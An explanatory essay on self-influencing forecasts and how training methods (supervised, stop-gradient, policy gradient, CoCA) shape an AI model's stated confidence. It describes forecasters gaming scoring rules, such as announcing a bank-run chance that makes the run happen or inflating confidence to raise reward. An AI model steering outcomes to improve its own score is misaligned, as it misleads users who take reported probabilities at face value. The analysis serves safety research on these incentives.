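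Greaves also discussed a *deliberational* causal version, in which people treat the credence they are leaning towards as evidence and keep revising it until they have no reason to change it. According to Treutlein and Hudson, who study AI forecasters, this version leads to fixed points when the forecast is linked to the outcome but doesn't cause it. The evidential version leads to the best-scoring report. This result doesn't apply to the original Leap, where Bob's confidence helps him jump.

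### Fitting beliefs to the world

Konek and Levinstein reply that Greaves's puzzles conflate evaluating a belief with evaluating the act of adopting it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective records what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake and should change what is in the basket. If the detective writes down butter when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the detective's record, so it is good to the extent that it fits the world, whereas an action is good to the extent that it makes the world fit what the agent wants.

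Konek and Levinstein therefore judge a credence by how well it fits the world as it is, including any effect the credence has already had. On their view, people are epistemically irrational if, given their evidence, they ought to consider some other credence more accurate than their own. If Alice's credence is 70%, her chance of promotion is 30%, so she ought to consider 30% more accurate. If her credence is 30%, her chance is 70%, so she ought to consider 70% more accurate. A credence of 50% is the only one that gives her no reason to prefer another. Emily is irrational if she takes the bribe, because she has conclusive evidence that the child is there. In all three cases, the credences that Konek and Levinstein accept are exactly the ones that match the chances.

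This verdict on Emily needs an extra assumption. If she has convinced herself there is no child, she considers her own beliefs perfectly accurate. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a rule that people who know the objective chances must use them to estimate accuracy, even when their own credences differ. They admit that the rule isn't fully general, because someone could construct a case that rewards false beliefs about the chances themselves.

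Konek and Levinstein also answer the objection that Emily is passing up accuracy she could have had. Suppose you want to give your partner a present they really want. You could buy socks and slip them a pill that makes them want socks. This would match the present to the desire more reliably than paying attention to what they like, but in the wrong way. Similarly, Konek and Levinstein argue, a person should gain accuracy by fitting their beliefs to the world. Someone who cared only about accuracy might also build a particle collider or read their sister's diary to gain more of it, but it isn't irrational to do neither and believe what the evidence supports.

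This is a good argument for using the fixed point as the standard for beliefs, but a weaker one for using it as the standard for reports. Reporting is an act, and Konek and Levinstein accept that acts should be judged by their consequences. On their account, a speaker who cares only about the score has good practical reason to make the best-scoring report, even though it misstates what the speaker will believe.

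The philosopher James Joyce, as quoted in Sylvan's *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism*, instead limits this kind of theory to agents who are committed to using their credences in the usual ways, such as estimating truth values or setting prices for bets. By this test, Emily's bribe seems to fall outside the theory. She can see the child, so she would hardly accept bets at the odds a credence of zero implies.

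Sylvan thinks this restriction may be the most promising way to keep something close to the original theory without approving bribes like Emily's, but doubts that ordinary belief works like betting. Guesses and bets aim at accuracy much as actions aim at their goals, while believing something involves a commitment to its truth. A report that earns a score is more like a bet, so Joyce's version may suit scored forecasts better than everyday beliefs.

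### Beliefs about themselves

In Greaves's cases, a credence influences a separate event. Michael Caie, also in 2013, considered sentences about the believer's own credence. Take the sentence "I am less than 50% confident that this sentence is true." If your credence in it is below 50%, the sentence is true and your credence should have been 100%. If your credence is 50% or more, the sentence is false and your credence should have been 0%. The response function jumps at 50%, as in the Covid-19 example, and has no fixed point.

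Caie argued that the most accurate credences can then break the laws of probability. If your credences in the sentence and its negation add up to 100%, as those laws require, the most accurate choice is 50% for each. The sentence is then false, and the two squared errors add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If you keep 50% for the sentence but raise its negation to 100%, your credences add up to 150%, but the sentence is still false and the total error falls to 0.25.

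Konek and Levinstein don't accept this as a reason to be incoherent. They consider a version of Promotion in which Alice is certain to be promoted if her credence that she will be is below 50%, and certain not to be if it is 50% or more. Whatever she believes, she ought to consider another credence more accurate, so every credence is irrational. They compare her to someone choosing between two buttons whose payouts depend on her preferences. The button she prefers pays $50 and the other $100, and if she has no preference, one pays $10 and the other nothing. Whether she prefers a button or has no preference, her attitude is irrational too, and they attribute this to the situation, not the theory.

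In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) recommends suspending judgement in a similar case, the "Probabilistic Liar", in which a person's credence in a claim can be evidence that the claim is true. This is sensible for a believer, but a forecaster who must give a number can't suspend judgement.

### Leap as a test

Leap separates these positions most clearly, because every credence is accurate and the credences differ only in how uncertain they leave Bob. Suppose he arrives at the chasm with a credence of 60%. If he is asked to state his prior belief, he says 60%, and that report stays true. Konek and Levinstein would accept 60%, but also 5% or 95%. Joyce's restriction doesn't seem to rule out any of these numbers, since Bob could sensibly bet at odds that match whichever credence he adopts.

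For an agent who cares only about accuracy, both the evidential and the causal versions favour certainty. The expected squared error at credence x is x(1 − x), which is 0.24 at 60% and zero at 0% or 100%. Bob crosses the chasm at one of these extremes and falls into it at the other, but both have zero expected error, so accuracy gives him no reason to prefer either.

The problem is more serious if someone else makes the forecast. Suppose a coach announces Bob's chance of success, Bob believes it, and the coach is paid more for a better Brier score. The coach can guarantee a perfect score by announcing 0%, because Bob will then fall. A calibration check wouldn't catch this, because the forecast is perfectly accurate. A correctness bonus would favour announcing 100%, which would earn 1, while 0% would earn nothing.

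Even if every forecast is a fixed point, the forecaster can have a harmful incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues object to rewarding an expert for making outcomes more predictable, even when the forecasts are roughly accurate. Ideally, they would prefer that very capable AI forecasters not consider how to influence the world at all. Failing that, the forecasters should choose good fixed points over bad ones, which requires a measure of what is good besides accuracy.

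### What each standard requires of the speaker

A speaker who reports a prior belief needs to know only what they believed before speaking. Listeners must then work out how the report changed the probability. The climber's partner hears 70% when the chance is now 74%, and can correct for this only by knowing how stating a forecast affects the climber. In the setting Oesterheld and colleagues study, the forecaster knows the response function but the person asking for the forecast doesn't.

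To report a fixed point, the speaker must account for the report's effect before making it. Listeners can then take the number at face value. But in the bank-run example, the speaker must still choose among three accurate announcements, and honestly announcing 90% could ruin the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a forecaster that reports fixed points only where there is a single, desirable one. If no fixed point exists, the speaker has to decline to answer or make a conditional forecast.

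A speaker who aims for the most accurate belief must also know the response function, but uses it to choose which outcome to make more likely. The climber says 100% because saying so helps her climb, and a partner who takes her literally will overestimate her chance of success by 20 points.

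## How the training method decides which report emerges

To train a language model to state its confidence, developers choose a scoring rule and a procedure for updating the model based on its scores. If the stated confidence affects the outcome, the scoring rule alone doesn't determine what the model learns to say. Under the Brier score, one procedure leads to a fixed point and another to the best-scoring report.

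### Accuracy and influence

The slope of the expected score, which gave the error formula earlier, is the sum of two terms:

slope = g′(q)(f(q) − q) + g(q)f′(q)

The *accuracy term*, g′(q)(f(q) − q), pulls the report towards the success rate that the report currently produces, and is zero at a fixed point. The *influence term*, g(q)f′(q), pushes the report in whichever direction changes the outcome in a way that raises the score, and is zero if the report has no effect on the outcome.

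For the Brier score, the accuracy term is 2(f(q) − q) and the influence term is (2q − 1)f′(q). For the model whose confidence helps it, f(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q. At the honest report of 75%, the accuracy term is zero and the influence term is +0.1, so a training method that uses both terms raises the report. The report stops changing at 83.3%, where the terms are −0.133 and +0.133 and cancel.

In *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) split the slope in the same way for prediction models in general. One of their examples is a bank that judges default risk partly by how many credit lines a customer has open, which leads customers to open more. They note that earlier training methods for such cases mostly looked for stable points, using only the accuracy term.

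### Fitting reports to observed outcomes

In supervised training, the model reports q, the developer observes the outcome y (1 or 0), and the training step moves q closer to y. The Brier score is −(q − y)², and its slope with respect to q, holding y constant, is 2(y − q). Since y equals 1 with probability f(q), the average step is proportional to 2(f(q) − q), which is the accuracy term. The influence term never appears because the calculation treats y as fixed, even though the report affects it.

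Oesterheld and colleagues use *stop-gradient* for training that treats the outcome probabilities as constants when calculating slopes. The term comes from a function in machine-learning software that passes a number on unchanged but treats it as a constant in that calculation. If f has no jumps, such training can settle only at a fixed point. The choice of scoring rule affects only how fast it gets there, because g′(q) is positive for any smooth rule with a strictly curved G. With f(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q, both the Brier and the logarithmic score therefore lead to 75%, although the best-scoring report is 83.3% under the Brier score and 80.6% under the logarithmic score.

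Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train language models in this way. The model writes an answer, then the word "Confidence" and a whole number from 0 to 100. Just before it writes the number, it has a probability for each of the 101 possibilities. The training loss, which they call the tokenized Brier score, is the average squared error of all 101 numbers, weighted by those probabilities:

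loss = Σ wᵢ(y − i/100)²

Here wᵢ is the probability of writing the number i. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of writing 90 and a 20% chance of writing 40. If its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.68, and training shifts probability from 90 to 40. If its answer is right, the loss is 0.08, and training shifts probability from 40 to 90. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right.

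Li and colleagues trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on 2,000 HotpotQA questions. On other questions from the same dataset, expected calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model. So training with a proper loss doesn't guarantee good calibration. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the data, the architecture and how the optimization proceeds also matter.

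In this format the number comes after the answer, so it can't affect whether the answer is right. If a developer used the same loss but had the model state its confidence first, the loss would score all 101 numbers against the one answer that followed the number the model wrote. The loss wouldn't favor a number for leading to better work, because it would score every other number against the same improved answer. The model should then settle at a fixed point, to the nearest percentage point. This is an inference from the form of the loss, as Li and colleagues tested only confidence stated after the answer.

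### Stable reports and convergence

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the first one produces. A report graded by a strictly proper rule is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

A developer can check whether a report is stable from the outcomes of a single model. To confirm that the report scores best, they would have to compare it with every alternative, scoring each on the outcomes it would have produced. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives this as one reason why stable points are easier to find and verify.

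A developer can reach a stable report by refitting repeatedly. Each round, the developer collects many outcomes at the current report, then replaces the report with the observed success rate. For the model that checks its work when its confidence is low, the success rate at report q is f(q) = 0.9 − 0.4q. Starting from 90%, refitting gives 54%, 68.4%, 62.6% and 64.9%, and it converges to 64.3%. The reports alternate between too high and too low because the slope of f is negative. Each round reduces the distance from 64.3% to 40% of its previous size because the slope has magnitude 0.4.

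Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most that the outcome distribution can shift per unit of change in the model, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss. For a single report graded by squared error, β and γ are both 2, so this reduces to Banach's condition that the slope of f stays strictly between −1 and 1.

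If f is too steep, refitting can fail even when an accurate report exists. Suppose f(q) = 1.1 − 1.2q for reports between 10% and 90%, which makes 50% accurate. Starting from 60%, refitting gives 38%, then 64.4%, then 32.7%, moving further from 50% each time. Small gradient steps avoid this. If each step covers a tenth of the gap between the report and the success rate, the report goes from 60% to 57.8%, then 56.1%, and converges to 50%. For yes-or-no outcomes, small enough steps reach a nearby fixed point whenever the slope of f there is below 1, however negative it is.

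Perdomo and colleagues' general guarantee for gradient steps has a stricter condition. With squared error, the sensitivity must be below one half, because the guarantee has to cover models with many parameters.

Neither method can find an accurate report if none exists. In the Covid-19 example, where every forecast is self-defeating, refitting would alternate between 0% and 100% forever, as Perdomo and colleagues show for an almost identical case. A milder jump in the chance of success could easily arise with language models. Once their models were trained, Li and colleagues had them revise any answer with a stated confidence below 50%. Training had scored the original answers, so the threshold didn't affect it. If they had scored the revised answers, the chance of success would probably have jumped at 50%.

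These convergence results also rest on assumptions that large neural networks don't meet, notably that the loss curves upwards as a function of the model's weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as a response to the model's predictions, so the loss needs to curve upwards only as a function of those predictions, as the Brier score does. But a language model uses the same weights for every question, so a training update that corrects one report can disturb another, and the way the data responds to the reports may also change during training.

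### Rewarding the reports that score well

A policy gradient grades only the number that the model actually wrote, using the outcome that followed it. It then makes that number more likely in proportion to the reward. Over many attempts, the average step follows the slope of

expected reward = Σ π(q)R(q)

where π(q) is the probability of writing q and R(q) is the average reward after writing it. R(q) already includes the effect of q on the outcome, so a number that leads to better outcomes earns more, even if the developer doesn't know that it has any effect.

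Suppose the model with f(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q writes 75% on half of its attempts and 100% on the other half, and the reward is the Brier score plus the correctness bonus. The model is right 75% of the time after writing 75% and 80% of the time after writing 100%, or 77.5% overall. A policy gradient scores each number only on the attempts where the model wrote it, while a supervised loss like the one in ConfTuner scores both numbers on all the attempts.

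| Number written | Average reward on its own outcomes | Average reward on all outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.563 | **0.600** |
| 100% | **0.600** | 0.550 |

The policy gradient makes reports of 100% more common and the supervised loss makes reports of 75% more common, although the model, the data and the score are the same. The correctness bonus does not affect the supervised comparison because it adds the same 0.775 to both rows.

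Policy-gradient training can find a higher-scoring report only if the model varies its reports. If every report is 75%, there are no other rewards to compare. The difference in average reward must also be detectable despite the variation between right and wrong answers. For the average rewards of 75% and 100% to differ by two standard errors, the model would need about 3,000 attempts with each. Under the Brier score alone, distinguishing 75% from the best-scoring 83.3% would take about 29,000 attempts with each. So a short training run could leave a model near its honest report even though the reward favours another one.

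If the report can't affect the outcome, supervised training and reinforcement learning lead to the same report. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe a model that sends court documents to the right office. One way to train it is to sample an option and give a reward of 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave that option. They show that, for a fixed correct answer, the average policy-gradient step is exactly half the step from the Brier score. They chose the supervised version because it reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. They would use reinforcement learning if they could see only whether the chosen office was right, and not which office was the right one.

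This example also shows that you can't tell from a method's name which terms it uses. If people saw the model's probabilities and reacted to them, the policy gradient in this example would still leave out the influence term, because it gives credit to the sampled option and not to the published probabilities. This extension is an inference from the example's formula. Rewarding answer tokens and confidence tokens separately also changes which effects a report gets credit for.

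Supervised methods can also account for a report's influence on the outcome if the developer estimates that influence. Izzo and colleagues estimate it from recorded changes in the data as the model changed. In the refitting example, a report of 90% led to a success rate of 54%, and a report of 54% led to 68.4%. From these two rounds, a developer can calculate that the slope of f is −0.4. Adding the resulting influence term would lead to the best-scoring report of 61.1%, instead of the 64.3% reached by refitting alone. Oesterheld and colleagues describe another method, in which a model learns to predict the score each report would earn and then picks the report with the highest predicted score.

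Izzo and colleagues consider this an improvement because they want to minimize loss on the data the model produces, and stable points can be far from that minimum. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the stable point because they want reports that listeners can take at face value. A bank setting lending rules may care most about the loss, but a user who reads "83%" needs the actual probability to be 83%.

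### Where training ends in the bank-run example

The two methods differ most when there are several fixed points. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, the chance of a run after an announcement of q is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The slope of f at its fixed points is 0.4 at 10%, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. Each round of refitting multiplies a small distance from a fixed point by the slope there, so repeated refitting moves the forecast away from 60% and towards 10% or 90%. After 14 rounds of refitting, a forecaster that starts at 55% announces about 11%, and one that starts at 65% announces about 88%.

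A policy gradient on the Brier score behaves differently, even if the forecaster only tries announcements close to its current one. The table compares the two methods from three starting points.

| Starting announcement | Supervised fitting ends at | Policy gradient ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 3% |
| 55% | 10% | 100% |
| 65% | 90% | 100% |

Starting from 55%, a forecaster trained by supervised learning comes to announce a small risk, and the bank probably survives. One trained by policy gradient moves from 55% to 100%, where a run is about 95% likely. Its dividing line is at about 52% rather than the fixed point at 60%, because above 52% the gain from making a run more predictable outweighs the loss of accuracy. The 3% in the first row is only a local optimum, with an expected score of −0.08 compared with −0.05 at 100%. A forecaster that tried a wide range of announcements would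 find the higher score from any starting point.

A forecaster that maximizes its score would favor some fixed points over others even if it had to report one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point that lies between others can't have the highest score. In this example, the Brier score rules out 60% and gives 10% and 90% the same score, although one report probably saves the bank and the other probably ruins it.

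With stop-gradient training, the result depends on the starting point and the details of the procedure. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer because the training doesn't select fixed points by how well they serve the forecaster's goal. But a chance starting point can still lead to a forecast that causes a bank run. Treutlein and Hudson concede that such forecasters may influence outcomes while finding a fixed point, with bad consequences. They conclude that the safest forecasters would predict only things they can't influence.

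### Resolved and live questions

Developers can remove the influence during training by using questions whose answers are already settled. If a model predicts the result of an election held last year, its forecast can't change the result. The response function is flat, so the influence term is zero, and supervised training and policy gradients both reward the honest probability. Treutlein and Hudson make this argument for models trained on historical data, where learning to influence outcomes would bring no advantage.

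This covers only the outcome being forecast. If the model states a probability and then keeps reasoning towards a final answer, that probability can still affect the answer, even when the question is old.

Old records can also reflect past forecasts. Suppose a newspaper had regularly announced a 30% chance of a run for banks like the one in the example. Runs would have followed about 25% of the time, and a model trained on those records would learn to forecast 25%. Publishing that forecast would lower the chance of a run to about 20%. Training on the archive amounts to one round of refitting, and the model would need new data to get closer to 10%.

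Forecasts on live questions can't affect the outcomes if the developer keeps them private until the questions resolve. If the developer publishes them and uses a policy gradient on the results, the reward includes any influence the forecasts had on the outcomes. Supervised training on the same results would leave out the influence term.

A language model would be slow to learn to influence the public through its forecasts, because each attempt has to wait for an event. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* makes a similar point about bank loans, where the effects of a new model may take years to appear. A language model that answers exam questions can make thousands of attempts in a short time. A model is therefore more likely to learn how its stated confidence affects its own work than how its forecasts affect the world. This is an inference, and it assumes that both effects exist.

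### Whether a trained model pursues the score

The slope of the expected score describes which reports training makes more common, but not what the model will do in a new situation. A model trained on resolved questions might learn to report whatever its knowledge of the world implies. On a live question, it would then look for a fixed point, a number that remains true once published. Or it might learn to work out which report will score best. Both habits produce identical reports when the report doesn't influence the outcome, so the training data can't distinguish them. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model may pursue a different objective on new predictions even if its training set the right incentives.

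Treutlein and Hudson likewise expect a model's behaviour on live questions to depend on the kind of reasoning it learned in training. A developer would have to test the model on questions whose outcomes its reports can affect to find out which kind it learned. For example, if an event has probability f(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q when the model reports q, a model that knows this and is scored with the Brier score would say 75% if it matches its report to the resulting probability, and 83.3% if it maximises its expected score.

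### Choosing between training runs

Even if every training run uses a stop-gradient, the incentive to influence outcomes can return when the developer compares the runs. Oesterheld and colleagues, drawing on work by Krueger and colleagues, give the example of an automated search over training settings that keeps the setting with the highest total score. Each model's score depends on the outcomes its own reports produced, so the search rewards influence that the stop-gradient kept out of the training updates.

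Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of the model with f(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q. Training moves each version's report towards 75%, but the runs stop at different times and leave reports scattered between 70% and 85%. If the developer keeps the version with the best Brier score, it will tend to be the one whose report is closest to 83.3%. If the developer adds the correctness bonus, it will tend to be the one with the highest report. The differences in score are small, so the developer would need many test questions to detect them reliably. Further stop-gradient training would also move the chosen version's report back towards 75%, unless the developer had selected a setting that prevents this, such as a very low learning rate.

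## Confidence stated before or during the work

If the response function is flat, all the training methods compared so far favour the honest report under a strictly proper rule. How much they can mislead a model therefore depends on how much its stated confidence changes its work. Stated confidence should change the work most when the model writes the number before it starts or partway through, because it then computes every later token from text that includes the number.

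### How an early number can change the answer

After stating low confidence, a model might check its work, as in the earlier example with f(q) = 0.9 − 0.4q. It might also search for information, give up early or decline to answer. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, any stated confidence that makes the model more likely to decline lowers its success rate.

The software around the model can have a similar effect. To save money, a developer might give the model less time on questions where its early confidence falls below a threshold, or pass those questions to a stronger model. If the developer scores the report against the system's final answer, f jumps at the threshold, even if the reported number doesn't affect the model's own reasoning.

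To measure the response function f, an experimenter has to change the stated confidence and keep the question the same. A correlation between stated confidence and accuracy across different questions isn't evidence of influence. Suppose a model says 90% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, and is right at those rates. Its accuracy rises with its stated confidence, but if it would have done equally well on each question after writing any other number, f is flat for every question.

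### Evidence that confidence guides behaviour

Most of the evidence concerns internal confidence, which researchers estimate from the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers or from its activations (the values it computes in its intermediate layers). Written confidence is the number or phrase the model produces when asked how sure it is. Only written confidence is a report in the sense used here, because only it becomes part of the text.

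Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, changed a model's internal confidence directly. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to decline. They measured how its activations differed between questions where it strongly preferred answering over declining and questions where that preference was weak. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model declined 28.2% of these questions without any shift, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

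The analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence away from the option to decline and towards the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence. The first figure may overstate the role of the model's confidence that it was correct, because the confidence measure included the probability of declining, which is very close to the behaviour the measure was meant to explain.

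The effect of internal confidence on success depends on how we count refusals. As confidence rose, accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. But the model answered far more questions, so the share of all questions it got right rose from about 20% to about 50%. Internal confidence would therefore have a large positive effect on success under a scoring rule that treats refusals as wrong answers, and a small negative effect under one that ignores them.

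This experiment doesn't measure f, because the researchers changed activations rather than a written number. They also asked four models for written ratings in a separate run. The ratings helped predict which questions each model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for its answer probabilities. The models didn't see these ratings when they decided whether to answer, so the ratings can't have caused the decisions.

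In a follow-up study from June 2026, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence in writing. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings predicted correctness and how well they predicted this choice. For correctness, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

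Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the ratings predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Confidence calculated from answer probabilities showed no such gap on average. For the four models that answered without extended reasoning, Kumaran then removed the part of the written ratings that these probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness only about as well as chance (median AUROC 0.49).

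These results suggest that a written number partly reflects how ready the model is to stick with its answer. Kumaran attributes both the number and the later choice to a shared internal state, and doesn't claim that the number causes the choice. If that is right, replacing the written number might leave the internal state almost unchanged. The response function could then be nearly flat even though internal confidence strongly guides the model's behaviour. It would be steeper if the model uses its own written number as evidence about how to proceed.

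### Changing the text instead of the activations

Irrelevant text can change both a model's confidence and how much it checks its work. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages of Shakespeare in front of maths problems. They took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had already written, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. It finished its reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of cases without the irrelevant text and in 46% of cases with about 16,000 tokens of it. With the added text, it also wrote "wait" about half as often. When asked for its confidence at the same point, the model gave the top rating in 41% of cases without the added text and 85% with it.

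Confidence rose as checking fell, but the irrelevant text could have caused both changes separately. Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much a short insertion can affect accuracy. They added "Wait, let's check everything again." to reasoning that models had produced with the irrelevant text present. On olympiad problems, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% for Gemma 4 31B and from 67.8% to 68.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. When they also removed the irrelevant text, accuracy reached 71.8% and 69.3%.

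A low number would probably prompt less checking than an explicit request to check. If writing 20% instead of 90% raised accuracy by 1.3 points, the average slope of f would be about −0.02. With the correctness bonus, the best-scoring report would then be about 1.5 points too low for a model that is right about 75% of the time. This estimate is rough because the models in this experiment already checked much of their work, and a model that rarely checks might gain more accuracy from writing a low number.

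Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, tried to change models' confidence by changing the wording of their reasoning. They searched the reasoning for words and phrases associated with a high probability for the chosen answer. These included "option" and "maybe", while "let check" was associated with a lower probability, so the cues didn't always match what a human reader would expect. They then instructed seven models to avoid or to use the five strongest confidence-raising phrases. The table gives the accuracy of four of these models.

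| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the phrases | Told to use the phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 27.4% | 50.1% | 29.7% |
| Phi-4 mini | 66.0% | 65.4% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 | 75.9% | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 79.5% | 73.4% | 71.4% |

Some of these changes are very large, but they don't measure the slope of f. Qwen3 improved under both instructions and the Phi-4 reasoning model got worse under both, so the instructions must have changed something besides confidence. An instruction about wording can also make a model more careful or distract it from the question.

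### Forcing a number and measuring accuracy

The direct way to estimate f is to make a model state a particular confidence and then measure its accuracy, which none of these experiments does. For example, an experimenter could begin each response with either 20% or 90%, chosen at random, then let the model continue and grade its answer. Random assignment keeps the lower number from being paired more often with hard questions, as it usually would be. Dividing the difference in accuracy by 0.7, the difference between the two stated confidences, gives the average slope of f between them.

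Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose this kind of test for *outcome performativity*, an earlier term for predictions that change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a company will fail may refuse it a loan that would have kept it going. In the test, Gower-Winter and Krempl assign predictions at random and compare the outcomes of the two groups. Applying the test to language models is an inference.

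They also estimate how many cases each group needs. If S is the sum of the two success rates and d is the difference between them, the number for a test at the usual 5% significance level is

N = 3.84 × S(2 − S) / (2d²)

In the earlier example where confidence helps, with f(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q, forced reports of 20% and 90% lead to success rates of 64% and 78%. The experimenter needs about 81 answers per group for the test to detect this difference about half the time. If the slope is only 0.02 and the success rate is near 75%, the number rises to about 7,300. Detecting the effect 80% of the time requires roughly twice as many answers in either case. That is practical for exam questions but would be difficult for long tasks.

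Gower-Winter and Krempl's simple test assumes that a prediction has the same effect in every case. This might be far from true for a language model. Stating low confidence could lead the model to do useful checking on questions of medium difficulty but give up on hard ones, and the two effects could cancel out in the average. The experimenter should therefore try every confidence value on the same questions, several times each, and estimate the slope separately for easy and hard questions.

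A forced number can also be implausible. A model that would have written 95% may treat "10%" as a mistake, and its reaction would be weak evidence of its normal behaviour. Forcing numbers about 10 points above and below the model's usual report would avoid this and measure the slope where the model normally reports. It would also need larger samples, because halving the difference between the success rates quadruples the number of answers required.

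Some of the effect might come from having any number in that position. A control condition could label the same digits as a question number, which would separate the effect of the digits from the effect of their meaning. Counting checks, searches and refusals would also show how the number affects the work.

A developer who estimated the slope could predict the error. If the slope is 0.05 and the best-scoring report is 80%, the error formulas give an overstatement of 1.5 percentage points under the Brier score alone and 4 percentage points with the correctness bonus.

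### Training a model to state its confidence first

CoCA is a reinforcement learning method for models that state their confidence before answering. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, designed it. (They are a different team from the one that made ConfTuner.) The model writes a number between 0 and 1, then its reasoning and its answer. Training repeats these steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same question, each with its own stated confidence.
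2. A program marks each answer right or wrong.
3. The share of right answers becomes the target for every confidence report in the group.
4. Each report earns minus the squared difference between the report and this target.
5. Each answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
6. For each kind of reward, the program subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. It uses the confidence result to update only the confidence tokens and the answer result to update only the tokens that follow.

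The table shows an invented group of four attempts, two of them right, so the target is 50%.

| Stated confidence | Answer | Brier score against its own answer | CoCA's confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Right | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| 60% | Wrong | −0.36 | −0.01 |
| 50% | Right | −0.25 | 0 |
| 80% | Wrong | −0.64 | −0.09 |

The report of 90% has the best Brier score because that attempt happened to succeed, but it gets the lowest reward under CoCA. The model wrote the number before producing the answer, so the group's success rate is a better guide than the single outcome to how likely success was at that point.

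Li and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on maths problems. The 3-billion-parameter model's expected calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions, which weren't part of the training. The 7-billion-parameter model improved less on factual questions, where its calibration error fell from 0.58 to 0.26. Its maths accuracy was 47.9%, compared with 50% to 52% for versions trained only to answer correctly.

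CoCA's early confidence report was available after about 10 tokens, while a model trained with Damani and colleagues' method needed about 840 tokens on maths problems to work out an answer and then rate it. The later report was better at separating right maths answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with CoCA's 0.73, but the early report did slightly better on code and factual questions.

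### How much credit remains for influencing the outcome

Judging by its reward formula, CoCA should largely stop a model from gaining by influencing its own success, though Li and colleagues didn't design it for that purpose.

When f(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q, a policy gradient on the Brier score favours reporting 83.3% over the honest 75%, because it scores each report against the outcomes that follow that report. Suppose the model gives each report on half its attempts. CoCA compares both reports with the same target, which averages 75.8%. The 75% report is less than a point from that average and the 83.3% report is 7.5 points from it, so training favours 75%.

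A small incentive remains because each answer contributes to its own group's target. In a group of G attempts, changing one answer from wrong to right raises the target by 1/G. Let p̄ be the group's expected success rate and q̄ the model's average report. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the slope of a report's expected reward relative to the group is proportional to

2(p̄ − q) + (2/G) f′(q)(q − q̄)

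The first term pulls the report towards the group's success rate. The second term is the remaining credit for influencing the outcome, which shrinks in proportion to 1/G. It is zero when the report equals the model's average, because changing the shared target then helps that report no more than the others.

CoCA lists a batch size of 128 × 16, which would be consistent with 16 attempts at each question. If G = 16, the slope is 0.2, and the model reports 85% when its average report and success rate are both about 75%, the influence term is +0.0025 and the accuracy term is about −0.20. If training instead used the Brier score on each report's own outcome, the influence term would be +0.14.

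The separate rewards also remove the direct incentive to write a number that helps the model succeed, because the reward for a right answer applies only to the answer tokens. Combined with the shared target, they should make CoCA lead to a report close to a fixed point, much as stop-gradient training does.

Dividing by the standard deviation can introduce a different error. If the reports in a group are close together, the size of the update then barely depends on how far they are from the target, so its direction matters most. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time and makes 16 attempts at each question. All 16 are right in about 61% of groups, so most updates push a report of 97% towards 100%. This can happen even if the report doesn't influence the answer.

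### What the ablation shows

Li and colleagues compared CoCA with a joint version that applied both rewards to the whole response, so that the confidence tokens also earned credit for a right answer. If the two rewards are simply added, the slope for a report q becomes approximately 2(p̄ − q) + f′(q). With f(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q, training would favour a report of 87.5%, although the model would succeed only 77.5% of the time.

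| Questions | ECE, separate rewards | ECE, joint rewards | AUROC, separate | AUROC, joint | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 49.9% | 52.8% |
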